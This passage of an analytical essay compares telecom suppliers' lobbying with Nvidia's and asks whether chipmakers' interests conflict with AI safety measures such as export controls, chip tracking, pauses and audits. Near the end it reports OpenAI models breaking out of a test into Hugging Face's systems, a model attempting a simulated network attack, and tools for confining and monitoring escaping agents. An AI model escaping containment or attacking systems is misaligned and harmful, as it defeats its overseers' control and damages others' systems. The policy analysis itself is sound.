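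The results were mixed. In September 2016 the Commission published an action plan that included the goal of 5G in one city per country by 2020 and a promise to explore a venture fund. But Oettinger had already wanted Europe to lead in 5G from 2020, so the companies probably influenced the form of the target more than the ambition behind it. They mostly lost on net neutrality. The regulators had received almost half a million responses to their consultation, largely from members of the public, and at the end of August they issued final guidelines close to the draft, though they noted that operators could use slicing for specialised services.

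The companies did well on a target that few voters knew about and badly on a rule that hundreds of thousands of people had written in to defend, as Culpepper would expect.

Net neutrality rules apply to operators rather than equipment makers, but Ericsson and Nokia could sell more equipment if operators expected higher returns. Chipmakers have the same indirect interest in rules on AI models. The joint appeal by suppliers and their customers also resembles Nvidia's forum in Britain, although the 17 companies published their requests, so these can be compared with the outcome.

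### Ericsson and the Swedish ban on Huawei

In October 2020 the Swedish telecom regulator barred companies in its 5G spectrum auction from using equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei or ZTE. It acted on the advice of the armed forces and the security service, and gave operators until the start of 2025 to remove any such equipment they already had. Ericsson's chief executive, Börje Ekholm, opposed the ban even though Ericsson stood to gain Huawei's Swedish orders.

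Ekholm said publicly that the ban restricted competition. He also texted the trade minister, Anna Hallberg, pressing her to get the decision changed and complaining that Sweden was currently a really bad country for Ericsson. The newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* revealed the messages in early January 2021, and reporters took the complaint as a hint that the company might leave. China accounted for less than a tenth of Ericsson's sales, but it was building the world's largest 5G network, and its government had warned that Swedish companies could suffer.

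Ericsson had an interest in ending Sweden's ban on Huawei 5G equipment and direct access to a minister, but its request to lift the ban failed. Swedish courts upheld the ban in 2021 and again in 2022. In July 2021 Ericsson won only about 2% of a large Chinese 5G order, compared with about 11% in an earlier round, and its quarterly sales in mainland China were 2.5 billion kronor (roughly $290 million) lower than a year before.

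Ekholm lobbied directly, backed by the structural power of a large employer. His effort is the closest telecom precedent for Nvidia's campaign to keep selling to China, because in both cases a company asked its own government to put trade ahead of the advice of security officials. However, Nvidia wanted permission for its own sales, while Ericsson defended a competitor's sales to prevent retaliation.

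The two companies also faced different institutions. The Swedish constitution prevents a minister from telling an agency how to decide an individual case, so Hallberg, the minister Ericsson lobbied, may have lacked the power to help even if she had wanted to. Jensen Huang could take his case to a president who had the authority to approve the sale.

### Cisco's national programmes

Cisco, an American maker of internet routers, began signing agreements with governments about a decade before Nvidia's tour of world capitals. It signed the first agreement under its Country Digital Acceleration programme with France in February 2015. Cisco promised $100 million for French start-ups, a sum it doubled later that year, and offered to train 200,000 people in networking. In January 2016 it announced $100 million for Italy and about $1 billion for Britain over three to five years. The programme has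 since reached about 50 countries.

Cisco's agreement with France already contained much of Nvidia's approach to governments: a memorandum with a head of government, money for start-ups, training for engineers, and a promise to help with national priorities. It gave Cisco access and a chance to set the agenda, since a ministry that plans its digital future with a router company will probably pay a lot of attention to networks. But the French government already had a digital strategy when it signed, so Cisco may have fitted the agreement to French priorities rather than influenced them. The sums are also hard to judge because they combined investments from which Cisco hoped to profit with training it already offered around the world.

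Cisco's programme may have been less binding than Nvidia's. Its courses prepared students for Cisco certificates, but they also taught protocols that every manufacturer's routers use. A ministry could therefore take the training and buy its next router from another company. Engineers who learn to program in CUDA have fewer options for switching to another company's chips.

### Where the analogy holds

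Telecom equipment makers usually sold to licensed operators, which bought networks every year and employed engineers who could judge the offers. British Telecom could drop its favoured suppliers because it knew what exchanges should cost. In AI, the buyers with this knowledge are the hyperscalers. A ministry ordering its first cluster lacks it, and so is in a weaker position than national phone companies were.

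Governments could also attach conditions to telecom operators' licences. Sweden, for example, never had to regulate Huawei directly, because it could tell operators what they were allowed to install. Few countries license AI data centres this way, so a government with doubts about a chip supplier has to rely on its own purchasing or pass a new law.

AI today is much more like the telecom industry of the 1980s than modern telecom, where common standards let a phone work on any company's network. A program written for CUDA works only on Nvidia's chips. Müller found a similar constraint in telephone exchanges, which had to fit the network a country already owned. This "input specificity" made it expensive to change supplier even when others offered better prices. Software made up more than half of the value added in a modern exchange. European governments and companies later agreed on shared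 standards, and buyers gained a wider choice. There is no evidence in this history that the dominant suppliers would have adopted such standards unprompted.

The number of suppliers is a bigger difference. The two leading makers of network equipment together held about 35% of the world market in 2010, whereas Nvidia shipped about 65% of AI computing power in late 2025. A country in a dispute with Huawei could buy from Ericsson or Nokia. National telecom markets used to be just as concentrated, but their suppliers were domestic and had the political support of local factories and unions. Nvidia has no such support in most of the countries it sells to. Its structural power outside the United States comes mainly from its product, and could fade faster than power based on a coalition of voters if a good substitute appeared.

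A telephone exchange could stay in service for decades, while a government may want to replace its accelerators after about five years. Replacing them so often gives the government more chances to change supplier, but it also needs money and the supplier's goodwill far more often. The short life of accelerators also makes vendor finance riskier. When One.Tel collapsed, Lucent kept a nearly finished network that another operator might have used. A lender that repossesses five-year-old accelerators will get much less.

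Export licensing is the biggest difference between how AI chipmakers and telecom-equipment makers deal with governments. The Cold War allies restricted telecom sales to the Soviet bloc, but Lucent did not need Washington's approval for each ordinary customer. Nvidia may need approval for a whole class of buyers, so it has to lobby the US government to sell abroad. A foreign government that buys from Nvidia is therefore also dealing with the United States.

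### What the telecom cases predict

Governments that favour a supplier for sovereignty's sake are likely to pay too much, and may not notice for years. European telecom subscribers paid high prices for decades while officials talked about national technology. The risk is greatest for a country that protects a domestic chipmaker. A country that commits to Nvidia faces a related problem, because it too can no longer threaten to buy elsewhere.

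Large customers may bring relief before governments do. Noam attributes the decline of the postal-industrial complex partly to banks, airlines and other big users, which hired their own telecom specialists and began to demand cheaper service. He calls their alliance with the newer computer companies a "services-information coalition". Companies such as Google and Anthropic, which can use chips other than Nvidia's, are in a similar position today. If their demand leads to good software for rival chips, smaller public buyers will benefit without having paid to develop it. But those buyers may keep paying the old prices if the large companies don't share the software.

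The Lucent and Nortel cases suggest that losses on vendor finance will come late, all at once, and when the supplier's other sales are falling. Nvidia could absorb far larger losses than Lucent or Nortel could, but the local cloud companies it supports could not. A government that has entrusted its national computing project to one of these companies could have to choose between bailing it out and leaving a data centre idle. Nvidia's $390 billion of supply commitments may expose it to greater losses than its vendor finance does, because Lucent lost slightly more on unsold goods than on bad loans.

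Suppliers also seem to find it easier to persuade a government to adopt a target or programme than to win an exemption from a rule that the public or the security services care about. The manifesto and the Swedish ban fit this pattern, but Nvidia's success with the H200 does not. Two telecom cases are too few to establish the pattern, and the difference between them and the Nvidia case may lie in how much a single official can decide.

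These six cases are a poor guide to how often suppliers get their way. Ekholm's messages became famous because a newspaper obtained them, and Lucent's loans because they failed. A supplier that privately lobbied a ministry and got a slightly larger order would probably not appear in any history. Telecom also offers no example of one foreign company supplying most of the world's networks, so it can't show how hard such a company would bargain or how long its lead would last. Governments worried about spying through telecom equipment, but they had little reason to ask whether the quantity of equipment was itself dangerous. Some AI safety proposals raise that question about computing power.

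## Does the interest in selling compute conflict with safety policy?

Some proposals for making AI safer would keep accelerators away from certain buyers, track them after sale, or limit how much computing anyone may use to train a model. Nvidia and AMD make their money by selling as many accelerators as they can. Anyone who concludes from this that chipmakers obstruct AI safety needs three premises about each measure:

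1. **Cost:** it would reduce the chipmaker's sales or raise its costs.
2. **Motive:** the chipmaker opposes it for that reason.
3. **Safety:** it would make AI safer.

The argument that selling compute conflicts with safety policy holds only if a rule would cost the chipmaker money, the rule would improve safety, and the chipmaker opposes it for commercial reasons. Motive is the hardest to establish, because people tend to believe in what they sell. The Search Engine podcast episode *One man could slow down AI. He won’t. Why?* (2026) asks whether Jensen Huang's bet that AI is safe is "conviction, insulation, salesmanship, or something else". No single statement of his can answer that. Comparing his positions on several policy measures is more useful, since a sincere belief and a commercial motive sometimes predict different positions.

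### Export controls

Export controls reduce chipmakers' sales, at least over several years, once supply has had time to grow. Nvidia and AMD have both argued against strict controls. AMD's Lisa Su did so before the Senate in 2025, and both companies lobbied in 2026 to soften the defence bill's chip provisions. In remarks prepared for two House committees on 1 December, Nvidia's Huang warned against repeating "the same mistake we made with 5G" and letting China lead in AI infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

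A day earlier, Nvidia had said it had "confidence in Congress" to help decide which chips, and how many, could go to countries of concern (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). The two statements are compatible, because a company can accept that Congress sets the limits and still argue for loose ones.

The safety case for controls starts from the fact that the most capable models need very large numbers of accelerators, and Chinese companies can't yet make enough good ones. Controls therefore slow Chinese developers down and limit how many AI agents a hostile army or hacking group could run at once. They may also give American developers enough of a lead to spend time on safety without being overtaken. This last claim is the weakest, since American companies could use the lead to race each other instead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario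 Amodei, supports controls and wrote in July 2026 that "we should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China".

A test from the same month gives some idea of the gap between Chinese and American models. British and American government institutes compared Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with leading closed American models, Woodward and Rogoyski report. One task was to attack a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the leading American models completed 28.5. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. Effective export controls would produce a gap like this, but American developers also have more money, which could help explain it. Woodward and Rogoyski think the gap is narrowing.

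One of the two main safety arguments against controls is that they speed up the Chinese chip industry by reserving its home market for Huawei. Sastry and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper that chips are a useful lever for governing AI partly because so few companies can make them. If China builds a complete supply chain of its own, its chips will be beyond the reach of American licences, audits and location checks.

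The other argument is that AI safety requires the United States and China to work together. Huang made this argument to the journalist Ezra Klein in September 2026, saying that unsafe AI in either country would harm everyone, according to Huxiu. Two governments are less likely to tell each other about accidents or agree on limits while one is trying to hold back the other's industry.

Neither argument is as strong as Huang suggests. The Chinese government favoured domestic chips even when Washington allowed Nvidia's, so looser controls would not necessarily have kept China dependent. Controls also don't rule out cooperation, since the United States signed arms-control treaties with the Soviet Union in the 1970s while restricting technology exports to the Soviet bloc. Washington could even trade controls for a safety agreement, although in 2025 the Trump administration seems to have traded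 them for rare earths.

Much of the disagreement over export controls is about timing. The controls probably do the most good in the next few years, while Huawei can't meet Chinese demand, and the most harm once it can. Someone who expects dangerous AI by 2030 therefore has good reason to favour them, but a separate Chinese supply chain is a bigger worry for someone who expects it in 2045.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in export controls, which hold back Chinese competitors, some of which give their models away, and leave more chips for American buyers. Huang has accused the leaders of AI companies of spreading fear for "ulterior reasons", and Woodward and Rogoyski, who don't sell chips, suggest that some developers' warnings about their own models amount to "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt" from companies that need to raise money. But *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*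 (Hong, 2026) reports that Amodei has also called for slower development of capable models. That would presumably reduce Anthropic's revenue, though a slowdown that applied to everyone would also protect the companies already in front. Export controls could be good or bad policy even if Anthropic's support and Nvidia's opposition are both selfish.

### Location verification

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to check where advanced chips are after they are sold. MIT Technology Review read the draft as allowing the check to be a data centre inspection, a statement from the company, or a signal sent to the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

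The signal method relies on the speed of light, which in optical fibre is about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a request and gets a reply 5 milliseconds later, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. The chip must also sign its reply with a secret key, or another machine could reply in its place. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is far away, because a busy network causes delays too.

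None of this would cost Nvidia much to build. The risk is that tracking would end sales that now reach smugglers through intermediaries, and would frighten legitimate Chinese customers. The second risk materialized in 2025, when the Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20. According to a report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology".

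Nvidia replied in August with a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies its author as David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official. Reber compared a kill switch, a built-in way to disable a chip remotely, to a car dealership keeping a remote control for the parking brake. He argued that any such switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", since an enemy who discovered it could use it too. He cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with built-in access for its own agencies. Researchers soon found flaws that let people tamper with it.

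This is a good argument against kill switches, and many security experts would accept it, but it hardly applies to location verification, because a chip can report its location without letting anyone turn it off. Reber did mention phone-finding features, but only to say that optional software under the user's control is not a hardware backdoor. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* nevertheless interpreted the post as urging American policymakers to drop tracking proposals as well. It also notes that Nvidia published the post in English and Chinese, so the company was reassuring customers in China while arguing with Washington.

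In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, recalled that when technical safeguards came up in private, the reaction from Nvidia's staff was "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) adds that Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's questions about his account. Foster has an interest in the bill, and he says Nvidia "never put anything in writing". The association also speaks for companies whose chips may be harder to track than Nvidia's.

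But Nvidia's own product supports Foster's account. In December 2025, three months before the association's objection, the company announced Fleet Intelligence, which it now requires smaller foreign cloud companies to use. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the software combines data from the servers with communication delays, as in the Singapore example. BIS audits use customers' location records. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the software is free, and expects the new policy to affect Nvidia's partners in Malaysia and Singapore most.

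Nvidia announced the new requirement on 30 November 2026, and Bloomberg's reporters described it as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. The timing suggests a commercial motive. In 2025 Nvidia still hoped for large sales in China, and tracking threatened them. By late November 2026 it had told investors to expect almost no sales there, and Huang was due to appear before Congress the day after the announcement. Nvidia could fairly reply that it objected to hardware controls and has only introduced software, or that the software took time to develop. But Nvidia would not have had a tracking product on the market if it thought tracking was technically unworkable.

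Some conflict remains. Under its own programme, Nvidia decides which customers to check, and it has left out the big American cloud companies. Under the Chip Security Act, the government would have more say. Tracking chips benefits AI safety mostly indirectly, because it helps only as far as export controls do. Tracking could become more valuable if governments agreed to limit the training of very large models, since each would want to know where the others' chips were.

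### Compute thresholds and reporting

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model's developer has extra legal duties. President Biden's 2023 *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report safety tests for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also required companies to report any computing cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second.

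The second threshold equals about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100s at their top 8-bit speed. If a developer keeps its H100s working at 40% of that speed, each performs about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and about 16,000 of them would reach the first threshold, 10²⁶ operations, in three months. At $30,000 each, those chips would cost $480 million. A developer with that much to spend wouldn't cancel its order to avoid a few million dollars' worth of testing and paperwork. It might train a slightly smaller model to stay under the limit, but it could still use the spare chips to serve customers.

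The cost premise is therefore weak for thresholds that only trigger reporting. It would be stronger if chipmakers saw reporting as a first step towards limits. A government that knows where the largest clusters are, and has defined what counts as a large training run, could cap such runs more easily.

Neither Nvidia nor AMD appears to have campaigned publicly on thresholds for AI safety rules. Nvidia's *Lobbying Report* for the second quarter of 2026 lists no bill about duties for AI developers. Trade associations have been more outspoken. TechNet, which had Nvidia as a member in 2025, opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. That bill would have required safety plans, outside audits and incident reports for models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The governor vetoed it. TechNet also represents Google, Meta and other companies that the bill would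 have affected directly, so its position is weak evidence of what Nvidia wanted.

Fixed thresholds also become less effective as safety policy over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, and models that the thresholds were meant to cover fall below them. The advantage of thresholds is that a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, long before anyone can test what the model can do.

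### Federal override of state laws

Huang opposes state-by-state regulation of AI. On 3 December 2025, the day he met Trump at the White House, he told reporters that it would bring the industry to a halt and endanger national security, and that a federal rule would be wisest. Eight days later, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Huang probably made little difference to the executive order, although the dates fit together well. Trump had publicly called for a single federal standard in November, and a draft of the order had leaked that month. Investors and AI developers had been asking for such a standard since the spring. An executive order can't cancel state laws, so the White House (2026) proposed a national framework for Congress to enact, but Congress had not done so by July 2026. AMD's view on state laws, if it has one,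 is not widely known.

State laws on AI models affect chip sales only through developers. If a law delayed a new model by a month, the developer might use fewer chips that month, or it might do more testing, which also needs chips. Huang's objection therefore seems to come more from a general belief in fast progress than from expected lost sales, though that belief also serves Nvidia's interests. Whether a federal override would make AI less safe depends on what replaces the state laws. A demanding federal law would be better than fifty weak state laws, but overriding state laws without replacing them would remove duties that developers now have.

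Hong reports that in September 2026 Huang said companies should answer for harm under existing law before lawmakers write new rules for AI, and accused AI developers of "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have". In *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, an account of Huang's interview with Klein, 董 adds that Huang meant exemptions from antitrust and product-liability law. Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, so Huang was defending one set of state rules after opposing another. Under the rules he defended, developers would usually pay rather than chipmakers.

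### Open models

Limits on open models would reduce Nvidia's sales. In July 2026, while Washington was considering a ban on Chinese AI models, Nvidia and 24 other companies signed a letter defending open models. Huang wrote that they "strengthen safety and cybersecurity", and he later told senators that they can help researchers examine and improve AI. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* (2026) explains that open models also benefit Nvidia commercially because companies can run them on their own machines or rent from a regional cloud provider. Unlike Google and Amazon, these buyers have no chips of their own to use instead of Nvidia's. Huang said early in 2026 that open models already produced a quarter of all tokens, the pieces of text that language models generate.

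The safety argument for open models has merit, because outside researchers can study their inner workings in ways that a closed model's owner seldom allows. But nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, and users can strip out its safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the government test, and Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the ability to break into a weakly defended company network unaided is no longer limited to a few closed models.

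However, a US ban on using Chinese models would not keep them from criminals, who could still get them from servers in other countries. Closed models can also do damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, the platform Nvidia has since agreed to buy. It is therefore unclear whether restricting open models would make AI safer, and Nvidia may be right to defend them even though doing so is profitable.

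### Limits and pauses

A limit on the size or number of training runs would conflict with a chipmaker's interest more directly than any other measure. According to 董, Huang told Klein that a 1-gigawatt AI factory costs $50 billion to build, and that the world may need a billion times as much computation as it used to. During a year-long pause in training, developers could still use their chips to run existing models, but they would have less reason to order more for the next generation of models.

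Huang has repeatedly dismissed the fears behind such proposals. He told CBS News in September 2026 that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. When Klein asked about AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes societal collapse, Huang replied that it was "not grounded on science". Scribner (2026) points out in *Enough predictions* that Hinton himself had called such estimates a "wild guess". Huang is right that nobody can calculate the probability, but that counts equally against his own figure of zero, because someone with no evidence either way would have no reason to rule out a catastrophe.

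Jensen Huang has said that AI companies should sometimes hold back. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) contrasts his CBS interview with an earlier remark that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. Huang told CBS that the industry should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should". Days later he told Klein that a laboratory that can't control its AI should not release it, and TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems* (2026) reports that he wanted any laboratory that couldn't contain its experiments to shut down.

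Nvidia would lose a customer if a large AI laboratory shut down, so these remarks go against its interest if taken literally. But Huang leaves it to the laboratories to judge whether they have lost control, and a company under pressure from competitors will be slow to admit it. The proposals he rejects would give that judgment to someone else. He also doesn't seem to think that any laboratory currently meets his condition, so the remarks put little of Nvidia's business at risk.

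Nvidia could act on its own, since it ships about two-thirds of the world's new AI computing power. 董 reports that Huang said Nvidia would never supply computing power to systems that humans had no part in evaluating. If the translation is accurate and Nvidia meant to enforce this, the condition would be stricter than anything the US government has asked for. It is unclear how Nvidia would check whether humans had taken part.

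AMD has said much less than Nvidia about pauses and catastrophic risk. That doesn't mean it supports limits, since it has as much to lose from them relative to its size, and Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, is already arguing against them.

### Audits and incident reports as a test of motive

A chipmaker's position on AI model audits and incident reporting helps to separate its beliefs from its commercial interest, because these measures hardly affect chip sales. An audit takes some of a developer's staff time and computing, but the developer still buys its accelerators. If Huang opposed even these measures, a sincere belief that AI needs no oversight would explain his opposition better than lost sales would.

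Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, supports audits. At the All-In Summit, a technology conference, he proposed third-party evaluations modelled on financial audits, according to Huxiu's *黄仁勋最新Allin现场对话录，揭秘 AI 时代的权力图谱与生存法则* (2026). He also wanted companies to investigate real accidents, find the root cause and change their procedures. He backed auditors again in an interview with Klein, according to Dina's *'Don't ship the product'* (2026). Companies could investigate accidents internally without reporting them to a government, and neither Nvidia nor AMD seems to have taken a prominent position on compulsory incident reporting.

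Huang put his support in writing on 29 September 2026, when he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use;
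- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes problems.

The accord is for companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable AI models. Nvidia develops models too, but its customers will do most of the work. The accord doesn't limit computing power or create any legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on the same day Trump reaffirmed his support for building data centres quickly, although 55%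 of Americans in a recent poll thought it would be good to slow AI development. The accord suits Nvidia about as well as any safety agreement could, but there is no evidence that Nvidia wrote the terms.

Nvidia had signed something similar before. According to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*, it joined Adobe, IBM and five other companies in making voluntary commitments under the Biden administration, including testing models internally and externally before release. Its support for voluntary testing therefore goes back at least three years and did not begin with Trump.

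The table compares what each measure would cost chipmakers with the positions they have taken.

| Measure | Likely cost to chipmakers | Nvidia | AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | High over several years | Argues for looser limits | Argues for looser limits |
| Location verification | Low to build; possible lost sales in China | Resisted in 2025, now requires its own version | Lobbied on the bill; joined the 2026 effort to soften the package |
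| Thresholds that trigger reporting | Very low | No prominent position | No prominent position |
| State laws on AI models | Low and indirect | Prefers one federal rule | No prominent position |
| Restrictions on open models | Moderate | Opposes | No prominent position |
| Limits or pauses on training | Very high | Opposes, unless a laboratory has lost control | No prominent position |
| Audits of models | Almost none | Supports; signed the accord | Did not sign the accord |

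Nvidia generally opposes policies most strongly when they would cost it the most, as one would expect from a company protecting its sales. The main exception is state laws, which Huang opposes even though they would cost Nvidia little.

The pattern also fits a sincere belief that safety is a problem for engineers, since audits and testing, unlike pauses, are engineers' tools. The best way to tell this explanation from the commercial one is to look at a measure that is technically straightforward but commercially awkward, such as location verification in 2025. An engineer who cared only about whether it worked would have supported some version of it, but Nvidia waited until its Chinese sales had mostly gone. This favours the commercial explanation, though it is only one case and Nvidia's worry about hackers may have been genuine.

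### Where the interests agree

Huang told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80% of its development effort into verifying that its chips work as designed. He thought AI laboratories put 80% of theirs into new capabilities and 20% into safety, and that they should gradually reverse that split. Doing so would probably make AI safer, and it might also increase Nvidia's chip sales.

Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 accelerators and uses 20,000 for safety testing and the rest for capabilities. It could reach Huang's ratio by moving 60,000 from capabilities to safety, which would not increase Nvidia's sales. But if it kept 80,000 on capabilities, it would need 320,000 for safety, or 400,000 in all. No laboratory would go that far, and Huang was speaking of effort rather than chips. Still, testing takes a lot of computing, because evaluators run a model through thousands of tasks and often use other models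 to monitor it.

Nvidia already sells products for controlling AI agents. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) describes the company's Open Agent Safety Platform, released on 28 September 2026, the day before the accord. One part, OpenShell, confines an AI agent to an isolated environment and restricts its access to files, networks and passwords. The other, Sentry, runs on separate Nvidia processors and can stop an agent within milliseconds if it tries to escape. An Nvidia vice president said the platform could have prevented the Hugging Face break-in if laboratories had been using it. Nvidia has an interest in making that claim, and nobody had tried the platform in that situation, but isolating agents and monitoring them from outside are sensible precautions. Hong observes that fast AI development and stronger protection against rogue agents would both increase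 demand for chips.

Chipmakers also have a reason to prevent a serious accident, since one could lead to the limits they want to avoid. But this shared interest in safety is weaker than it looks, because Nvidia receives the revenue from an extra sale now, while the harm from a disaster would come later and fall mostly on other people.

Officials can expect a chipmaker to give useful help with AI safety testing, isolation and monitoring, all of which run on its hardware. They should get advice on whether to limit computing power from others, and preferably not only from AI developers, who want to buy chips and hold back their competitors.
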